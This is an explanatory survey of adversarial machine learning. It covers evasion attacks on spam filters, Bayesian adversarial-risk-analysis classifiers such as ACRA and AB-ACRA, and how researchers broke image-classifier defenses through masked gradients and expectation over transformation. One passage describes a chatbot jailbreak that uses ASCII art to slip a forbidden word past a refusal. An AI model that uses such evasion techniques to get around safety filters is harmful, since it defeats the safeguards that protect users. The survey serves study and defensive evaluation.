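# Whether Bayesian attacker uncertainty helps against adaptive white-box attacks on machine learning

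## What are white-box attacks, adaptive attacks and attacker distributions?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that the inputs a system receives in use resemble the examples it learned from. The field exists because an opponent can break this assumption. For example, a spam filter learns from old email, but once it is running, spammers find out what it blocks and write differently. Fraud detectors, malware scanners and the classifiers that screen requests to language models have the same problem.

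Some defenders write down a probability distribution over attackers (who they are likely to be, what they want, what they know) and choose the defense that does best on average over it. Security researchers usually apply a harsher test, asking whether a defense survives an attacker who knows it completely and optimizes against it. It is not obvious that a distribution over attackers helps at all against an attacker who knows the distribution.

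### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. It differs from poisoning, which alters the training data.

Suppose a spam filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word appears mostly in spam and negative if it appears mostly in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights in a message and blocks it if the total is above zero. An advertisement for pills scores 3. The sender has to name the product, but he can add "meeting", which has a weight of −2, and "minutes", which has a weight of −1.5. The total falls to −0.5, so the filter lets the full advertisement through.

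The numbers in that example are invented, but the effect is real. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested a naive Bayes filter, a standard statistical design that works roughly as above, on a public collection of emails. When they added a single word to spam messages, chosen because it is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50% on average, with large swings between repetitions. The choice of word matters. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), words more typical of legitimate mail than of spam helped the spammer against a naive Bayes filter, but random words and merely common words did not.

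Evasion also works on systems very different from spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the user draws the word in ASCII art.

To say anything precise about such an attack one has to fix the attacker's goal, his knowledge and the changes he can make. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write the attack as an optimization problem. If $g(x)$ is the filter's score for a message $x$, and $x_0$ is the message the sender would have liked to send, he looks for

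$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures how far the altered message has moved from the original. For spam, $d$ might count the words he has changed. The goal here is the lowest score he can reach, and Biggio and colleagues explain why he should not settle for a score just below the threshold: the defender could stop such a message by nudging the threshold. Other goals are possible, since a sender may care about one particular message or about getting anything at all through.

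The limit $d_{\max}$ represents what the attacker can do. Without a limit the problem is meaningless, because a spammer could always get past the filter by replacing every word, but the message would no longer advertise anything. The right limit depends on the domain. For instance, someone hiding malware in a PDF file may be able to add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

### What the attacker knows, and whether he uses it

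A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. For example, a white-box spammer knows the weight that the spam filter gives each word. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but may be able to submit inputs and see its decisions. A black-box spammer knows at most which of his messages arrived.

Gray-box knowledge covers the range in between. A gray-box spammer might know that the filter adds up word weights and have emails similar to its training data, but not know the weights themselves. Biggio and colleagues show how he can train a substitute filter on his own emails, work out an attack on it, and send the result to the real filter. If he can query the real filter, he can use its outputs to label his emails, which should bring the substitute closer to the real one.

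An attack on a defense is white-box only if the attacker knows the whole defense. *When Not to Classify* (2017) adds a detector of tampered images to an image classifier. In most of its experiments, the attacker knows the classifier but has "zero knowledge" of the detector. In one further experiment the attacker knows both, and only that experiment is a white-box test of the defense. By the same reasoning, if a defender builds her filter on a distribution over attackers, a white-box attacker knows that distribution too. He lacks only the results of random draws that the defense has not yet made.

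An adaptive attack is designed specifically for the defense under test, while a static test uses attacks chosen in advance or built against some other system. An attacker can know a defense in full and still not adapt to it. For example, a spammer with the filter's full table of weights might just paste in the list of innocent words that worked on last year's filter. Researchers do something similar when they test their own defense with a published attack at its default settings. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider such tests "of very limited utility". Researchers tuned existing attacks to existing defenses, so an old attack may fail on a new defense for reasons largely unrelated to the defense's strength.

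An attacker can also adapt without inside knowledge. A spammer can open an account with the email provider, mail himself variants of his message, and keep the words that get a blocked message delivered. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* formalized this as the problem of learning enough about a classifier to attack it, and gave efficient algorithms for classifiers that add up weights. In a separate study of spam filters, Lowd and Meek found that a sender with no feedback could get half of the currently blocked spam through by adding well-chosen words. Virus Bulletin describes their attacks with feedback as very effective. For machine-learning classifiers in general, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries.

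Common terminology blurs the distinction between white-box and adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks broadly enough to include adaptive ones, so a defense can be described as "robust to white-box attacks" even if the attacker in the test had full knowledge of the defense but used none of it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They say a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and should not rely on keeping the algorithm secret even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a slightly lower minimum for a compelling threat model, in which the attacker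 knows at least the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

The principle allows small secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. For example, a defense can keep secret the random values it draws for each new input, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. Adding the same secret random vector to every output is not acceptable, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output he expected from the output he got.

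An attacker distribution seems unlikely to pass this test. A defender can replace a leaked key because any other key works equally well, but her beliefs about spammers are useful only to the extent that they are accurate, so replacing them would make the filter worse. Those beliefs also affect the filter's verdicts, so a sender with enough queries can learn their effect without seeing the distribution.

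Rios Insua and colleagues write that perfect knowledge is "almost never the case in actual scenarios", except perhaps for insiders, and Lowd and Meek also call it unrealistic to assume that attackers have it. Vassilev and colleagues agree that the assumption is very strong but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because what attackers usually know is an empirical question, and a defender can believe that most of them know little without relying on that belief to protect her system.

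### Forecasting the attacker

The Bayesian defenses come from adversarial risk analysis (ARA), which goes back to *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009). Game theory, the older approach, generally assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows. ARA drops this assumption and is used to advise only one side, here the defender. The defender puts probabilities on what the attacker wants, believes and can do. She repeatedly draws an attacker from that distribution and works out his best move, and the frequency of each move is her forecast. She then picks the defense with the highest expected utility under the forecast. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to build a classifier called ACRA, whose uses include spam detection.

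A defender of the spam filter might believe that 60% of senders will change nothing, 30% will add one innocent word, and 10% will add as many as it takes to get through. These are three attacker types, and the types with their probabilities make up her attacker distribution. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) separates three kinds of uncertainty she faces. Aleatory uncertainty is about how things will turn out given both sides' choices. Epistemic uncertainty is about the sender's aims, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how the sender makes decisions. For example, he may calculate carefully or copy a word list from a friend. Security evaluation removes concept uncertainty by assuming that the attacker calculates, and does so against the real filter.

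Banks and colleagues argue for the method partly on grounds of cost. They object that defenders who use game theory tend to prepare for the most damaging thing an opponent could do, and so buy expensive protection against people who are often neither so ruthless nor so calculating. They do not regard this or their other objections as decisive. They also acknowledge that their own method carries the risk of misjudging how an opponent thinks, and compare this to an employee who asks for a raise after misjudging the boss and will probably be disappointed.

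Nothing in ARA restricts it to ignorant attackers. Rios Insua and colleagues represent a white-box attack as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker observes her move before choosing his own. She then needs a separate forecast for every defense $d$ that she might adopt, and chooses

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \int \psi_D(a,d)\, p_D(a \mid d)\, da,$$

where $\psi_D(a,d)$ is her expected utility when attack $a$ meets defense $d$, and $p_D(a \mid d)$ is the probability she gives to attack $a$ from someone who has seen $d$. The forecast still spreads over several attacks, because an attacker who has studied the filter has told her nothing about what he wants or how much effort he will spend. Full knowledge of the defense removes his uncertainty about her and leaves hers about him where it was.

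### Three things that go by the name of Bayesian or random

An attacker distribution represents the defender's beliefs about the attacker, and it does not by itself make the filter unpredictable. Once the defender has fixed these beliefs and computed the resulting rule, the filter gives the same message the same verdict every time, so a white-box attacker can work out the verdict before sending the message.

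Uncertainty about a model's weights comes from limited data. For example, a spam filter whose training mail contained the word "invoice" only four times can't reliably estimate how strongly the word suggests that an email is legitimate. A Bayesian model, such as a Bayesian neural network, keeps a probability distribution over its possible weights, updates it on the training data, and averages its predictions over the updated distribution. This calculation does not model an attacker.

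Deliberate randomness makes a defense unpredictable. For example, the filter might ignore a new random tenth of the words in each message. Rios Insua and colleagues class randomized responses as security by obscurity, but Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness from a known distribution as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. Researchers also disagree about whether randomness strengthens a defense. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) attributes the robustness of every randomized defense it examines to effects that a deterministic version can reproduce.

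The term "Bayesian" can be misleading in spam filtering, where a "Bayesian filter" usually means a naive Bayes filter. This kind of filter uses Bayes's rule to turn word frequencies into a probability of spam and contains no model of the sender.

### The question

A defender can express uncertainty about the attacker as a probability distribution and build that distribution into a defense. Does this lower the defender's losses when the attacker knows the defense, including the distribution, and optimizes against it?

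Whether a distribution over attackers gives "lower losses" depends on the comparison and on how losses are measured. The defender of the spam filter could compare her filter with one that ignores attackers, which is an easy baseline to beat, or with one designed for the worst sender without assigning probabilities, which is a harder baseline. She could count the spam that reaches inboxes from all senders, including lazy ones, or only the spam from the patient one in ten who have read her table of weights. Using a distribution over attackers could reduce the first count but leave the second unchanged or even increase it.

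## How does a classifier built on a distribution of attackers work?

To build a spam filter on a distribution of attackers, a defender needs a forecast of how senders will change their messages and a rule for classifying messages based on that forecast. In the general theory, the forecast can depend on the filter itself, so it can describe a sender who has read the filter's code. Researchers have made simpler assumptions in the filters they have built from this theory.

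### The defender moves first

Rios Insua and colleagues use the sequential defend-attack model for white-box attacks. In this game, the attacker sees the defense $d$ before choosing an attack $a$. The defender's expected utility is $\psi_D(a,d)$, and the attacker's is $\psi_A(a,d)$.

Game theorists solve the model backwards. For every $d$, they find the attacker's best response, $a^*(d) = \arg\max_a \psi_A(a,d)$, and then they choose the $d$ that is best for the defender given that response. The attacker doesn't have to predict the defender's choice, because he sees it before he acts. But the defender must know the attacker's aims and beliefs exactly to compute $a^*(d)$.

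ARA replaces that knowledge with a probability distribution $F$ over the attacker's utilities and probabilities. If $\Psi_A$ is the expected utility of an attacker drawn at random from $F$, the defender's forecast is

$$p_D(a \mid d) = \Pr\nolimits_F\!\left[\,a = \arg\max_{x} \Psi_A(x,d)\right].$$

If $F$ puts all its probability on a single attacker, the defender gets the game-theoretic answer back.

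The "given $d$" in the forecast matters because attackers can adapt to the defender's choice. Suppose 30% of spammers add the word "meeting" to their messages, and the defender is considering a new filter that ignores it. If she uses last month's attacks as her forecast, she will expect those spammers to keep adding "meeting", and the new filter will look excellent. If she instead predicts how spammers would respond to the new filter, she will expect many of them to switch to "minutes", and the filter will look only slightly better than the old one.

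For black-box attacks, Rios Insua and colleagues use a different model, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The defender's forecast of the attack is then the same for every defense $d$. Because the attacker has to guess the defense, the defender has to estimate what the attacker will guess.

### The decision rule in ACRA

A standard spam filter compares how common a message is among spam with how common it is among legitimate mail. This goes wrong if a spammer has altered the message, because the filter learned its frequencies from unaltered mail. ACRA, a classifier by Naveiro and colleagues, therefore adds up the evidence over every message the spammer might have started from.

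Write $x'$ for the message that arrives and $\mathcal{X}'$ for the set of originals that could have led to it, including $x'$ itself. Spam is $+$ and legitimate mail is $-$. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, ACRA blocks the message when

$$p(+)\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}'} p(a_{x \to x'} \mid x, +)\; p(x \mid +) \;>\; p(-)\; p(x' \mid -).$$

Here $p(x \mid +)$ is the share of unaltered spam that consists of message $x$, and $p(a_{x\to x'} \mid x,+)$ is the forecast probability that a spammer who starts with $x$ will turn it into $x'$. The right-hand side has no sum because Naveiro and colleagues assume that only spammers alter their mail. They also assume that the training mail is clean and that an alteration always has the same result.

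For example, take a filter that records only which words are present, and suppose that it receives "pills meeting". With invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

| Possible original | Share of spam | Chance that the sender turns it into "pills meeting" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills" | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| "pills meeting" | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| "meeting" | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to 1.59%. If 40% of all mail is spam, the left-hand side is 0.4 × 1.59%, or about 0.64%. If "pills meeting" makes up 0.4% of legitimate mail, perhaps because a pharmacy uses the same email provider, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.4%, or 0.24%. The left-hand side is larger, so ACRA blocks the message. A standard filter would compare 0.4 × 0.1%, or 0.04%, with the same 0.24% and deliver the message.

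ACRA's decision depends on the defender's forecast. If the defender thought only 5% of senders would add "meeting" to "pills", the left-hand side would fall to about 0.14% and ACRA would deliver the message. In this example, the decision changes when the forecast is about 10%.

It also depends on the cost of mistakes. In general, the right-hand side is multiplied by

$$\frac{u(-,-)-u(+,-)}{u(+,+)-u(-,+)},$$

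where $u(c,y)$ is the defender's utility when the filter's verdict is $c$ and the truth is $y$. In one of their settings, Naveiro and colleagues give a correct verdict 1 point, a missed spam −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. The ratio is then 11/2, which raises the bar in the example from 0.24% to 1.32%, and ACRA delivers the message after all.

The sum also affects messages that nobody has disguised. Suppose the bare message "pills" makes up 5% of spam and 0.05% of legitimate mail. A standard filter compares 2% with 0.03% and blocks it. Now suppose the defender forecasts only a 1% chance that a spammer would leave "pills" unchanged, because nearly all spammers would add an innocent word. ACRA multiplies the 2% by 0.01, gets 0.02%, and delivers the message. Naveiro and colleagues attribute ACRA's low rate of blocking legitimate mail to this effect, since a message that looks like obvious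 spam is probably innocent if a real spammer would have disguised it. But the same arithmetic also helps a spammer who does something the defender thought unlikely, such as sending his advertisement unchanged.

If the defender knew the spammer's aims and beliefs exactly, she could compute what he would do with each message, and every probability in her forecast would be 0 or 1. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego, 2020) shows that ACRA's rule then reduces to the 2004 classifier of Dalvi and colleagues, which assumes such knowledge and began the game-theoretic work on this problem.

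### Simulating the spammer

Everything in the rule except the forecast comes from ordinary training data. To get the forecast, the defender puts herself in the spammer's place. If he makes alteration $a$ and thinks that the filter will block the result with probability $p_a$, his expected utility is

$$p_a\, u_A(\text{blocked}, a) + (1-p_a)\, u_A(\text{delivered}, a),$$

and he picks the alteration that makes this largest. The defender doesn't know his utilities or his $p_a$, so she draws them at random.

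In their spam example, Naveiro and colleagues compute each utility as $\exp(\rho(Y-B))$, where $Y$ is the spammer's gain or loss, $B$ is the cost of the added words, and $\rho$ is the spammer's appetite for risk. The exponential makes the spammer risk-seeking, and so drawn to small chances of a large gain. $Y$ averages 5 if the message gets through and −5 if the filter blocks it. The cost per added word and $\rho$ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

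Take a draw with the middle values, so that a word costs 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.5. The spammer wants to send "pills". Suppose he thinks the filter will block it with probability 98% if he leaves it alone, 90% if he adds "meeting" and 92% if he adds "minutes". His expected utilities are about 0.32, 1.01 and 0.82, so he adds "meeting". In the next draw he might be more worried about "meeting" and add "minutes" instead. After $K$ draws, the estimate is a simple count:

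$$\hat p(a_{x\to x'} \mid x,+) = \frac{\text{number of draws in which the best alteration turns } x \text{ into } x'}{K}.$$

Naveiro and colleagues used 1,000 draws for each possible original when they measured ACRA's speed. With few draws, some feasible alterations may never be drawn, and the filter would assign them zero probability. To avoid this, the defender can add one to the count of every alteration, which gives each a small positive probability.

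The attacker distribution in this example is narrow. The gain from delivery has a standard deviation of only 0.1 around its average of 5, so all the simulated spammers value delivery almost equally, and all of them maximize expected utility. There is no separate type for a sender who never adapts, or for one who copies a list of words from a friend. The journal version of *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* explicitly assumes that the attacker will at least try to modify every malicious input. The method doesn't require such a narrow distribution. A defender could draw an attacker's type first and then the details, and Naveiro and colleagues mention random attacks and multiple attackers as possible extensions. Naveiro points out in the lecture slides *Adversarial ML* that any model of the attack could replace the expected-utility one.

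### What does the spammer think the filter will do?

The defender can make reasonable guesses about a spammer's profits and costs. His $p_a$ is harder to guess because it is his belief about her filter, which depends on what she expects him to do.

If the spammer expects the filter to block "pills meeting", he will add another word instead. If the defender foresees this, she should conclude that "pills meeting" probably comes from the pharmacy and deliver it. If the spammer foresees that, he should add "meeting" after all, and the reasoning repeats.

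To model the attacker's belief properly, the defender would need to know what he thinks about each part of her decision rule. One part is her forecast of his attack, so she would need a distribution over what he thinks she expects him to do. That in turn depends on what he thinks she thinks he believes. Rios Insua and colleagues compare this to level-$k$ thinking in game theory, where players differ in how many rounds of such reasoning they carry out. They suggest that the defender continue until she has no more information to add, and then use a distribution that expresses ignorance.

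In practice Naveiro and colleagues stop at the first round. They assume that the spammer's $p_a$ is close to a number $r$ that the defender can compute herself:

$$r = \frac{p(+)\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}'}p(x\mid +)}{p(+)\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}'}p(x\mid +) + p(-)\,p(x'\mid -)}.$$

This is the probability that the altered message is spam if every possible original counts in full instead of being weighted by a forecast. Leaving out the forecast removes the circular dependence. For "pills meeting" in the example above, the three shares of spam sum to 5.3%, and $r$ is about 90%.

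The defender then draws $p_a$ from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1, with mean $r$ and a variance she chooses to reflect how unsure she is about the spammer's beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues set the variance to a fraction $k$ of a maximum that depends on $r$. For "pills meeting", $k = 0.1$ gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so most simulated spammers would put the chance of a block between 84% and 96%.

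A white-box spammer doesn't have this uncertainty, because he can run the filter on "pills meeting" and see the verdict. His $p_a$ is therefore 0 or 1, except for messages so close to the threshold that simulation noise decides the verdict. The beta distribution leaves him out because Naveiro and colleagues set its maximum variance to keep it from concentrating near 0 and 1, a belief that they wrote "makes no sense in our context". Their choice is sensible only for a spammer who has to guess.

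The second departure from the sequential model is that the defender's forecast does not depend on ACRA's verdicts. She computes $r$ from the frequencies in clean training mail, before she knows what those verdicts are. In the example, ACRA blocks "pills meeting", but the forecast that led to this verdict still has 30% of the spammers who start with "pills" adding "meeting", which someone who had seen the final filter would not do. The general model, unlike ACRA's forecast, can represent such a white-box attacker through $p_D(a \mid d)$.

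### AB-ACRA: working backwards by trial and error

ACRA needs $p(x\mid +)$, the frequency of each complete message among spam. Naive Bayes filters supply this, but only by ignoring the connections between words. Many stronger classifiers, including most neural networks, estimate only $p(+\mid x)$, the probability that a given message is spam. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, extend the approach to such classifiers by sampling the originals that might lie behind an observed input. In place of ACRA's sum, the filter uses an average:

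$$p(+\mid x') \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(+\mid x_n), \qquad x_1,\dots,x_N \sim p(x \mid x').$$

In words, the filter guesses $N$ messages that the sender might have started from, runs the ordinary classifier on each, and averages the results.

The difficulty is in making the guesses. A crude method would be to treat all similar messages as equally likely originals, or to favor the most similar ones. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego report that explicit modelling of the attacker gives better forecasts. AB-ACRA does this with approximate Bayesian computation, a technique for situations in which it is easy to simulate a process forwards but hard to calculate backwards from its result. For each guess, the filter goes through these steps:

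1. Draw a message from a model of ordinary, unaltered mail.
2. Draw a label for it, spam or legitimate, using the classifier's own probabilities.
3. If the label is legitimate, leave the message alone. If it is spam, draw a spammer's beliefs and make the alteration that he would choose.
4. Compare the result with the message that actually arrived. If they are close enough, keep the original from step 1. Otherwise discard it and start again.

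Suppose that "pills meeting" arrives. The filter draws "pills", labels it spam, and simulates a spammer who adds "minutes". The result doesn't match the message that arrived, so the filter discards it. On a later attempt the simulated spammer adds "meeting", which matches, and the filter keeps "pills". On another attempt it draws "pills meeting" as a legitimate message and keeps that too. With the numbers from the ACRA example, about 14 of every 20 originals it keeps would be "pills" and 6 would be "pills meeting". The classifier gives "pills" a 98% probability of being spam and "pills meeting" a 14% probability. The average over the 20 is about 73%, so the filter blocks the message.

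The spammer in Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego's version of this algorithm is simpler than the one in ACRA. He gets utility 1 if the message goes through and 0 if it doesn't, and altering the message doesn't reduce his utility. He therefore makes whichever permitted change he thinks is least likely to get the message blocked. Only his beliefs vary from draw to draw, and these again come from beta distributions. In the spam experiment, the distributions are centered on the probabilities that the test attacker uses.

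Exact matches are rare when messages have many features, so the algorithm compares summaries. In the spam experiment, Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego used the 11 words, out of 54, that mattered most to the classifier, and accepted a simulated message if it differed from the email in at most one of them. They kept 20 originals for each email. With so few, two runs on the same email can keep different originals, which adds some randomness to the classifications. This approximation error shrinks as the sample grows.

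### Moving the simulation into training

Neither of these methods suits a large neural network that has to respond quickly. Gallego and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that simulates attackers while the network is learning. Naveiro describes the goal as a "robust adversarial posterior distribution":

$$\int p(\theta \mid \tilde D)\; p(\tilde D \mid D)\; d\tilde D.$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data, $\tilde D$ is a version an attacker might have produced from it, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The defender considers many attacked versions of her data, works out which weights each would support, and averages the results.

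The version that Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego describe has two sources of randomness. The first is the attack. For an image classifier, a simulated attacker changes the image $x$ a little at a time in the direction that makes the correct label $y$ less probable, with random noise at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x_t,\beta) + \mathcal{N}(0,2\epsilon).$$

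The step size $\epsilon$ and the number of steps are random too, with more steps representing a more persistent attacker. Ordinary adversarial training instead uses the most damaging change it can find within a fixed limit.

The second source is the network's weights, $\beta$. Training follows the usual rule of adjusting the weights to make the correct labels more probable, but adds noise to each adjustment:

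$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\beta \log p(y\mid x,\beta_t) + \mathcal{N}(0,2\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. Because of the noise, the weights don't settle on one value but wander among values that fit the data well. Half of the examples in training are clean and half are attacked. At the end the defender keeps several sets of weights and averages their predictions. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego kept five in their spam experiment. They used only the randomness in the weights there, because a word is either in an email or not, and the noisy steps need inputs that can change gradually.

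The random weights represent both the defender's uncertainty about the right network, as in any Bayesian neural network, and the attacker's ignorance of it. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego think it reasonable to assume that the attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or weights, so they have him attack a range of possible networks. A white-box attacker would know all five sets of weights and could attack their average directly.

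In the image version, every simulated attacker has the same goal, to make the classifier wrong, and the attackers differ only in persistence, luck and the weights they attack. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego note that a defender could replace this attacker distribution with the full model of random utilities and beliefs, though this would take more computation.

*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* develops a similar idea with a different algorithm. Standard adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the loss $L$ under the worst permitted change $\delta$ to the input. The Bayesian version replaces that maximum with an average over a distribution $\pi$ of changes:

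$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta)\Big] \quad\text{becomes}\quad \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\int L(\theta, x+\delta)\,\pi(\delta)\,d\delta\Big].$$

*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* introduces Abram, an algorithm that simulates the attacker while training the model. The paper presents averaging the loss over the attacker's possible changes as a way to avoid computing the maximum loss, which is difficult. For any given model weights, the average can't be larger than the maximum over the same changes. A low average loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss against an attacker who finds the worst change, unless the distribution gives most of its probability to changes that are nearly as bad.

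### What the simulations cost

ACRA simulates $K$ spammers for every possible original of every message it receives. If one simulated decision takes computation $G$, classifying one message takes $K \times |\mathcal{X}'| \times G$, where $|\mathcal{X}'|$ is the number of possible originals. That number grows quickly with the number of words the spammer can change. For a filter with 54 words, a message has 55 possible originals if the spammer can add or remove at most one word, and 1,486 if he can change up to two. With $K = 1{,}000$, allowing two changes requires about 1.5 million simulated decisions for a single email. If he can change any number of words, there are $2^{54}$ possible originals, about 18 quadrillion. Small grayscale images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so listing all the possible originals is infeasible.

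A defender can make the computation feasible by ruling out some attacks in advance, for instance by assuming that a spammer never adds more than two words. The filter then gives no weight to a spammer who adds three. The assumed limit on the attacker's abilities therefore depends partly on how much computing power the defender has.

Naveiro and colleagues also tried summing over a random sample of the possible originals. Using all the originals, ACRA classified 91.9% of emails correctly under attack and missed 17.7% of the spam. Using half, it classified 90.5% correctly and missed 19.9% of the spam, and using a tenth, it classified 84.1% correctly and missed 37.0%. The added errors are missed spam because the sampling version delivers a message unless its estimate exceeds the blocking threshold by two standard deviations. Using half of the originals typically halved the running time. In a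 separate test, spreading the work over a 16-core processor made it nearly five times faster.

AB-ACRA doesn't have to list the originals, but it discards every simulated message that fails to match. It discards more when inputs have more features, and loosening the standard for a match saves time but reduces accuracy. It also needs a model that can generate realistic unaltered inputs, which takes substantial work to build for images.

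Training-time protection avoids this extra computation when the classifier is in use, because the network only has to average the predictions of a few sets of weights. But the defender's beliefs about attackers are now part of the weights, so she has to retrain the network whenever her beliefs change. With ACRA or AB-ACRA, she can revise the attacker distribution and apply it to new mail the same day. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego give phishing detection as a field where choosing between the two approaches is difficult, because attackers adapt quickly to new defenses.

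## What must a defense withstand before it counts as robust?

A classifier can do well in a test against attacks either because it is strong or because the attack was weak. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each one. There are usually too many possible changes to search for the worst one, so testers run a particular attack instead. The accuracy they measure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have found harmful changes that this one missed.

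Random testing can't replace the search. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. They prefer mathematical proofs, which give a lower bound on robustness, where defenders can get them. But the proofs available in 2019 covered only the specific inputs checked, and the best defenses without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness.

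The current standard for testing comes largely from four papers from 2017 to 2020, all co-written by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Three of them re-test other people's defenses, nearly all for image classifiers. Many of the tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures of ten kinds of object. These tests let the attacker change the brightness of each pixel by up to about 3% of the full range, which is too little for people to see.

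### Detectors tested on weak attacks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten methods for detecting tampered images. Several of the defenders had relied on simple attacks to test their methods, such as the fast gradient sign method, which calculates once which way to change each pixel and then takes a single step. Its inventors designed it to illustrate a property of neural networks, not to be a strong attack.

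One detector, which examined the inner layers of a classifier, caught 99% of the images that simple attacks produced. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack, which refines the altered image over many steps but was not designed to evade the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught only 81% of the altered images and raised false alarms on 28% of the untouched ones. When they designed an attack specifically to evade the detector, it succeeded completely.

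Testing a defense against a strong attack isn't enough if the attack ignores the defense. Two other detectors caught about 98% of the strong attack's images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner then treated "tampered" as an additional class and searched for images that the combined system would put in a wrong class other than "tampered". The search succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

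The defenders had mistaken features of particular attacks for features of all tampered images. For example, one detector worked on handwritten digits because the borders of those images are almost always blank and standard attacks left faint marks there, but an attacker doesn't have to change the border. The detector had no effect on CIFAR-10, where the pictures fill the frame.

Five of the ten methods gave no extra protection against attacks designed for them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

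### Masked gradients

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness, and many of the defenders had tested their defenses with strong, many-step attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that seven of the nine relied on making those attacks malfunction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

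Most strong attacks on neural networks use gradients. For each pixel, the gradient measures how much the classifier's error would rise or fall if that pixel were slightly brighter. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. A defense masks its gradients if it makes this information useless without removing the images that fool the classifier.

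Thermometer encoding is a defense that can hide a classifier's weaknesses without removing them. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.67 gives the same row, so the gradient is zero and changing the pixel seems useless to an attacker. But a change from 0.69 to 0.71 turns another zero into a one, and enough such changes can still fool the classifier.

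The defenders knew that ordinary gradient attacks wouldn't work on these codes, so they built a special attack, which left the classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and his coauthors reduced that to 0% by keeping the real encoding when they ran the classifier but substituting a smooth ramp when they calculated gradients. Their attack also reduced the accuracy of a version that the defenders had trained on attacked images from 80% to 30%.

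In the original results, images that fooled a different classifier, copied over unchanged, reduced that second version's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can use any black-box attack and should therefore never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been malfunctioning.

### Attacking the average of a random defense

Randomized defenses cause a similar problem. If a network changes at random each time it runs, the gradient from one run describes a version that the attacker will probably never face again. An attack based on that gradient may succeed on that version but fail on the next.

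The attacker therefore works on the average over many versions. If $h(x,s)$ is the network's prediction for input $x$ when the random draw is $s$, he makes $n$ draws of his own, $s_1$ to $s_n$, and uses the mean of their gradients as his estimate for the average prediction:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\nabla_x h(x,s_1) + \cdots + \nabla_x h(x,s_n)}{n}.$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation. To use it, an attacker must know the distribution of the draws, which a white-box attacker does, but doesn't need to know the defense's next draw.

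The same idea works on the spam filter that adds up word weights (3 for "pills", −2 for "meeting", −1.5 for "minutes") and blocks messages with totals above zero. Suppose the filter now ignores each word with a probability of 10%, with a new random draw for every message. A spammer who tests "pills meeting minutes" on a single draw will probably see it pass and stop there. Over many draws, it gets through only about 83% of the time, because the filter sometimes ignores "meeting" or "minutes". If he plans for the average over many draws, he adds "agenda", also with a weight of −1.5, so that the message still passes when the filter ignores any one of the three innocent words. This raises the pass rate to about 97%.

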